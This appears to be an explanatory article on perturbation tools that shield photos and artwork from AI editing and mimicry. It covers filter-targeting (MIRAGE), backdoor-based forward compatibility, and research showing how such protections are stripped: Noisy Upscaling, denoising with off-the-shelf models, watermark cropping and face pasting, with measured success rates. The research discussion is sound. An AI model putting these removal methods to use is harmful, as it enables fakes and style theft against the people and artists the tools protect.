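*MIRAGE* gets its much higher scores by targeting the safety filter instead of the image generator. Commercial services run this filter on uploaded pictures before editing them, and refuse those that appear to break their rules. *MIRAGE* perturbs an innocent photo so that the filter wrongly classifies it as prohibited content, in most of the experiments sexually explicit material. The service then refuses to edit the photo, whatever the prompt.

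The companies don't publish their filters either, so *MIRAGE* also relies on surrogates. It uses eight open models that represent or classify images and searches for a perturbation that brings the photo close to prohibited content in all of them at once. This transfers better because a perturbation that misleads eight different models is less likely to exploit a quirk of one. Filters from different companies also have the same task, whereas their image generators may have little in common.

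The last row of the table counts refusals, which are less open to interpretation than the judge's verdicts. Protected photos looked slightly altered at the full budget. Refusal rates on the 48 photos of people were still between 75% and 90% at half that budget.

The protection lasts only as long as the filters keep making the same mistake. Companies change them without notice, and *MIRAGE*'s success against Grok fluctuated within a few weeks in June 2026. An adversary with enough skill and computing power can also undo the perturbation. Most importantly, a model running on the adversary's own computer has no such filter. The researchers suggest adding a PhotoGuard perturbation for this case and show a few promising examples, but the protector must again know which local model the adversary will use. A social network with a similar filter might also flag the owner's harmless photo as explicit.

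### Asking developers to keep old perturbations working

Salman and colleagues propose to remove the need for transfer. A company that develops image generators would offer a service through which people, or the platforms that host their photos, could immunize pictures against its models. When the company later trained a new model, it would plant the old perturbations in it as a backdoor, a pattern that the model learns in training to respond to in a particular way, in this case by spoiling the edit. A photo protected today would then stay protected against the company's future models, which the PhotoGuard paper calls forward compatibility.

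The PhotoGuard proposal depends on the same company making the perturbation and training the next model, so that it can make sure the perturbation still works on that model. With the earlier perturbations against facial recognition, one party made the perturbation and another trained the next model.

This argument shows that a willing developer could maintain the protection, but it doesn't give developers a reason to do so. The company would pay for the service and the extra training, while the benefit would go to people in photos who may not be its customers. *MIRAGE* suggests one incentive, arguing that harmful output hurts companies more, through lawsuits and damage to their reputation, than an occasional refusal does. Salman and colleagues write that policymakers may have to compel companies to take part.

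The technical work is also harder than planting a single signal. PhotoGuard fits a different perturbation to an existing model for every photo, so a new model would have to recognize a whole family of them. *GuardDoor* (2025) proposes a more direct design, in which a cooperating company retrains its encoder to recognize imperceptible triggers in protected images. The training objective keeps ordinary images working normally while making protected images produce a fixed, meaningless result, such as a black picture.

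Either scheme suits a company that runs its model on its own servers, where every user gets the version with the backdoor. If a developer releases the model's weights, users can keep an older version, swap in another encoder, or train the model further until it no longer responds to the signal. The PhotoGuard paper doesn't discuss this case separately, although its experiments used an openly available model.

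Companies would also have to recognize one another's perturbations. In the *MIRAGE* tests, services from OpenAI, Google and xAI edited nearly every PhotoGuard photo, which shows what happens without such recognition. Those perturbations came from another developer's model, so the tests cannot show whether any of the three companies has planted a backdoor for its own. If each company used a separate signal, all the signals would have to fit into one photo without becoming visible. A common signal would avoid that problem but give adversaries a single target to study and remove.

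## What the study of artists' protections implies for PhotoGuard

The best-known critique of protective perturbations comes from research on art, not photo editing. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three tools that artists use against style mimicry and concluded that people can easily bypass all three. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Co-author Florian Tramèr had objected in 2022 that anyone who protects a photo gets only one try. The experiments did not include PhotoGuard, so whether the conclusion applies to it depends on how similar the tools are and on a more general argument about who has to act first.

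### How the researchers tested the artists' tools

The tools were Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze and Mist work much like PhotoGuard's encoder attack but use different targets. Glaze's target is the same picture redone in another style, and Mist's is an unrelated image. Anti-DreamBooth instead searches for a perturbation that makes the denoiser predict noise badly. It repeatedly fine-tunes a model during the search so that the perturbation keeps working after an adversary's own fine-tuning.

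Acting as the adversary, Hönig and colleagues protected 18 works by each of 10 artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected images. They included five contemporary artists because Glaze's developers, Shan and colleagues, had objected that IMPRESS did little against the protection of artists whose styles the model had not already learned.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers tried four ways of weakening the protection. Gaussian noising adds random noise. DiffPure adds noise and then uses a diffusion model (here Stable Diffusion XL) to remove it. IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS with further cleaning steps and needs the model's weights. The most successful method, Noisy Upscaling, uses an upscaler, a model that enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail.

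Upscaling alone mostly preserves the perturbation. Glaze's developers had also tried compressing the picture to JPEG first, but the upscaler then magnifies the compression artifacts. Stable Diffusion's upscaler was trained on pictures with added random noise and has a setting for how noisy the input is. Hönig and colleagues therefore add random noise to the picture and use a high setting, so that the upscaler removes the perturbation along with the noise.

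For each artist, they generated pictures from 10 prompts, such as "a golden apple". Paid judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared two pictures at a time, one from a model fine-tuned on protected art and one from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals. They chose the picture of higher quality and, in a separate question, the one closer to the artist's style. With five judges per pair, each artist received 50 judgments per question:

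score = judgments preferring the imitation of protected art / (10 prompts × 5 judges)

If 20 of the 50 judgments favor the imitation made from protected art, the score is 40%. At 50%, judges choose that imitation as often as the other picture, so the protection makes no visible difference. A score near 0% means the protection nearly always spoils the imitation. The table averages the scores over the 10 artists and both questions.

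| Treatment before fine-tuning | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Gaussian noising | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Best of the four | 54.5% | 53.9% | 57.7% |

The median artist's score with Noisy Upscaling was also above 40% for every tool. The method did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), so the objection to IMPRESS does not apply to Noisy Upscaling.

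Hönig and colleagues describe their best imitations as indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of unprotected art. Only the last row supports that, and it overstates the adversary's success. For each prompt, it counts whichever of the four methods the judges liked best, and picking the highest of several noisy ratings raises the score even when the methods are equally good. Noisy Upscaling on its own stayed below 50%, so the adversary still lost a little quality. This loss matters little in practice, since an adversary can also generate four pictures and keep the best.

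Results varied considerably between artists. Noisy Upscaling scored 21% against Glaze for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. The researchers found that their methods did worst for artists whom the model imitated poorly even from unprotected works. A low score may therefore reflect the model's limits more than Glaze's strength, and an artist has no way to check which.

Even when nobody tried to remove it, Glaze did worse than its developers had reported. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned with a standard Hugging Face script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used. They report that judges preferred the imitation of protected art to the imitation of unprotected art about 30% of the time. That figure matches the result for the question about style; for quality, the result was 22%. They calculate that Glaze's own evaluation implies a rate of at most 10%. In that evaluation, imitation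 failed for 4% of unprotected art and succeeded for 6% of protected art, and the protected version should win a comparison only if at least one of those things happens, so the limit is their sum. The comparison between the studies is rough because they asked their judges different questions. But the researchers also ran both scripts on the same artist's protected works, and the standard script produced visibly better imitations.

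### The reply from Glaze's developers

Hönig and colleagues shared their results with the developers of Glaze before publication. The developers confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1.1 and some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 with what they called "short term tweaks". They also argued that because the upscaler replaces much of the picture with detail it generates, the more of the perturbation it removes, the more of the artist's detail it destroys. By their account, the damage is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art, while smooth, flat-colored styles such as cartoons are the most vulnerable to imitation.

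The larger disagreement is over whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues think having no tool is better than having an insecure one. Glaze's developers compare their tool to antivirus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. They expect artists to protect their images again as the tool improves.

Hönig and colleagues point out that art already online stays exposed even if the protection is later improved, because an adversary may have saved the old version or can find it in a web archive. The comparison with spam filters fails here, since an updated filter checks all the mail that arrives from then on, but an updated Glaze cannot change a file on someone else's computer. It can still protect new works, though an adversary who needs only 18 pictures to learn a style can often find enough among the old ones.

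There is less evidence about the newer versions. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 on only one artist, who works in a cartoon style, which Glaze's developers consider the easiest kind of art to imitate. Noisy Upscaling worked almost perfectly in that test, but the result is little evidence of how well it would work on an oil painting.

### The disadvantage of acting first

The dispute goes back to an argument that Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers, so the two critiques are not independent. The earlier one concerned Fawkes and LowKey, tools that perturb a person's online photos so that a facial recognition system trained on those photos will fail to recognize the person in new, unperturbed ones.

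The user has to choose a perturbation before posting. Whoever collects the photos can choose a model afterward, using newer techniques and knowledge of the tool. If the model fails, they can keep the photos and try again later. According to the study, this is therefore not an arms race, in which each side answers the other's last move. Improving the perturbation protects only photos posted later, so a better model still works on every photo already collected.

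They tested two ways of exploiting this advantage. In one, they ran Fawkes and LowKey on a public set of faces and trained a model to represent each person's perturbed and unperturbed photos alike. Before this training, the model misidentified users of the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterward, it misidentified users of the tools no more often than unprotected people.

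The other way was to wait for better models. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a facial recognition model from March 2021. But the original Fawkes also failed against older models and worked only on its own surrogate model, so this is weaker evidence about waiting than it seems. In a better test, on ordinary image classifiers, perturbations computed on several leading models from 2015 transferred well to other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

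Updating Fawkes did not restore a user's protection. When half of the user's photos carried the old perturbation and half the new one, a model that the new version could otherwise fool completely had an error rate of only 6%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit their argument to perturbations meant to spoil a model's training. They grant that someone who perturbs a picture to fool an already trained model normally has the advantage. PhotoGuard also targets a trained model, but its user posts the photo before the adversary chooses a model, and so is in the same weak position as a user of Fawkes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues apply the argument to PhotoGuard directly and call resisting all current and future methods "a nearly impossible requirement". The main exception would be the proposed backdoor, because developers would then adapt their new models to old perturbations.

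The argument shows that no perturbation can be guaranteed to keep working, since nobody can test it against tools that don't exist yet. It doesn't establish how soon a suitable tool will appear or how much work the adversary will have to do. LowKey, for example, still worked against MagFace, which came out two months later. Some adversaries can also wait longer than others. A company building a face database can wait for years, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30, but a person who wants a fake photo for a quarrel this week needs a tool that already exists.

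### What human sight proves

The other general argument is that human vision already recovers the content of a protected photo. It is harder to counter than the argument about timing because it doesn't depend on progress in AI.

People can recognize a friend in a blurred photo without being able to draw the missing detail, however, and a convincing fake needs that detail. PhotoGuard leaves most of the detail in place, because its small perturbation budget keeps the protected photo close to the original. The adversary therefore only has to find a model that is not sensitive to that particular pattern of changes, rather than reconstruct a lost picture.

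Although such a process was known to exist, the argument in 2023 left open whether an adversary would need a research team to carry it out or could use a free program. Later work gives a better idea of the effort required.

### Asking an image model to remove the noise

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, used general-purpose image models without further training. They gave each model a protected picture and a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". The open models, among them Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, encode the picture, add a little random noise, and then remove it while following the instruction. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of the pictures that were hardest for the open models, at a total cost of about $73.

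The paper's eight case studies cover six kinds of protection. These include Mist, a tool against face manipulation, three watermarks (hidden marks that identify a picture), and SIREN, a coating that shows whether someone has trained a model on a picture.

| Protection | What the figures measure | Before denoising | After denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (faces) | Faces the adversary can reconstruct | 0% | 77.8% |
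| Mist (art style) | Imitations with the right style among a classifier's first three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN (tracing of training data) | Tests that detect the coating | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC (watermark) | Pictures with a detectable watermark | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring (watermark) | Pictures with a detectable watermark | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE (watermark) | Pictures with a detectable watermark | 100% | 87.8% |

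Denoising worked better against some protections than others. Against Mist, it usually brought the right style into the classifier's top three out of 40, but the classifier's first guess was right for only 4.1% of imitations, up from none. Denoising defeated SIREN but left most of the Tree-Ring and VINE watermarks detectable. VINE hides its mark in the picture's coarse structure, which denoising tends to preserve. BlurGuard relies on a similar idea, so this result gives its approach some support. But VINE's mark is mostly near the picture's edges, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture and then resizing it cut detection to 6.6%.

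UnGANable is the closest of the six to PhotoGuard, because it protects a particular face against manipulation. It was built for an older kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). An adversary who wants to alter a face with a GAN first searches for the numerical code that would make the network generate that face, then changes the code. UnGANable's perturbation leads this search to a code for a different-looking person.

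Pleimling and colleagues started with 500 computer-generated faces and kept only those that UnGANable protected successfully, so the adversary's success rate without denoising was 0% by design. After Stable Diffusion 3 processed the pictures, a face recognition model matched 77.8% of the reconstructed faces to the originals. Using GPT-4o on the remaining pictures raised this only to 78.6%.

However, ordinary Gaussian smoothing already reached 63%. Gaussian smoothing did not help against PhotoGuard when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it, so UnGANable appears to be more fragile than PhotoGuard. The 77.8% is how well a free model did against a weak protection for faces, not an estimate for PhotoGuard.

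The researchers also tried to build a stronger UnGANable by running a denoiser, Stable Diffusion XL, after each step of the search for a perturbation. Of 17 faces that the adversary had previously reconstructed, the new version protected only three, and the other 14 (82%) still matched. The search stopped improving after about four steps. This shows that simply adding a denoiser to an existing method may not work. The test covered only 17 pictures and one search procedure, so it is weak evidence that no perturbation could survive denoising.

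### What carries over to PhotoGuard

Neither study tested PhotoGuard. Hönig and colleagues cite it as related work, and Pleimling and colleagues list it in a survey of published protections. The weakness of perturbations aimed at an encoder applies most directly to PhotoGuard. Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard's encoder attack minimize nearly the same loss, so a purifier that rebuilds a picture from its visible content should weaken all three. EditorClean, the purifier based on FLUX.1, has already weakened PhotoGuard this way. However, PhotoGuard allows changes of up to 16/255, twice the 8/255 that Hönig and colleagues used for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which should make its perturbation harder to remove and easier to see.

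The threats also differ in how much damage to an image the adversary can tolerate. Style mimicry uses many pictures, and the adversary needs only what they have in common. If purification ruins the brushwork in two of 18 paintings, a model can still learn the style from the other 16. PhotoGuard's adversary wants to edit one particular photo, so a purifier that subtly changes a face may spoil the fake. The Glaze developers' point about lost detail therefore matters more for PhotoGuard, especially since they found that pictures of faces are among those purification degrades most.

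An adversary who wants to change only the background or clothing can get around this problem by purifying the photo, editing it, and then pasting the face from the protected photo back into the result. The protected face looks normal to people, and the adversary doesn't need to run the finished picture through an AI model again.

Leftover noise can also protect more against fine-tuning than against editing, because a model trained on imperfectly cleaned pictures can learn the noise as part of the style and reproduce it in every imitation. With PhotoGuard, leftover noise affects one edit at a time. The adversary can retry with another random seed, prompt or purifier, and needs only one convincing picture. Someone imitating a style can retry too, but changing the purifier means fine-tuning the model again, which took 2,000 training steps in the experiments by Hönig and colleagues.

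On the other hand, fine-tuning changes the model, and Glaze lost much of its effect when only the training script changed. Ordinary editing does not change the model's weights. If the adversary happens to edit an unaltered file with the protector's surrogate model, the encoder is the same one used to compute PhotoGuard's perturbation, so the 30% result for Glaze has no direct equivalent. The comparable risk for PhotoGuard is that the adversary uses a different editing model.

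In the facial recognition study, posting one unperturbed photo was enough to break the protection of all the others. An unprotected photo does not weaken PhotoGuard's perturbation on other photos, but an adversary who wants a fake of a certain person, and doesn't care which photo it comes from, can use the unprotected one.

### False security and the value of a small obstacle

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cautious people will trust the tool and post photos they would otherwise have kept private. Hönig and colleagues say the same about artists. Neither paper measured how many people post more because of a protection tool. Any such effect is probably weaker for professional artists, who need to show their work to find customers, than for someone deciding whether to share a family photo. If the owner would have posted the photo anyway, a weak perturbation doesn't make it easier to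 misuse.

Strengthening the perturbation makes the photo look worse. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 and the second version of Mist altered images more visibly than their predecessors did, but still didn't stop Noisy Upscaling. PhotoGuard faces the same trade-off, and its distortion is already noticeable at the usual strength. That distortion affects every photo the owner protects, including the great majority that nobody will ever try to fake.

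The defense of these tools, despite such drawbacks, is that a small obstacle deters casual misuse. Salman and colleagues describe their aim as changing the economics of AI editing, and Glaze's developers argue that even temporary protection prevents real harm. The argument is sound in principle. Many people who would edit a photo on impulse as a cruel joke would give up if the first picture came out gray and distorted, so protection can be useful even if it doesn't stop a skilled attacker.

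PhotoGuard works best against someone who runs an open model with a familiar encoder on an unaltered file. In early 2023, a large share of people experimenting with AI editing worked this way. Today an impulsive adversary is more likely to upload the photo to a commercial service, and in the *MIRAGE* tests those services edited nearly all PhotoGuard photos without trouble. The person PhotoGuard is most likely to stop has installed an image generator at home, and is also more able than most to find a purifier.

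Even that person may get past the protection by accident when saving the picture as a JPEG. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult to tell how much harder PhotoGuard makes editing. They conclude that imperceptible perturbations are so far inadequate where the stakes are high. For lower-stakes photos, whether to use one depends on whether the owner can accept the visible noise and would have posted the photo unprotected.
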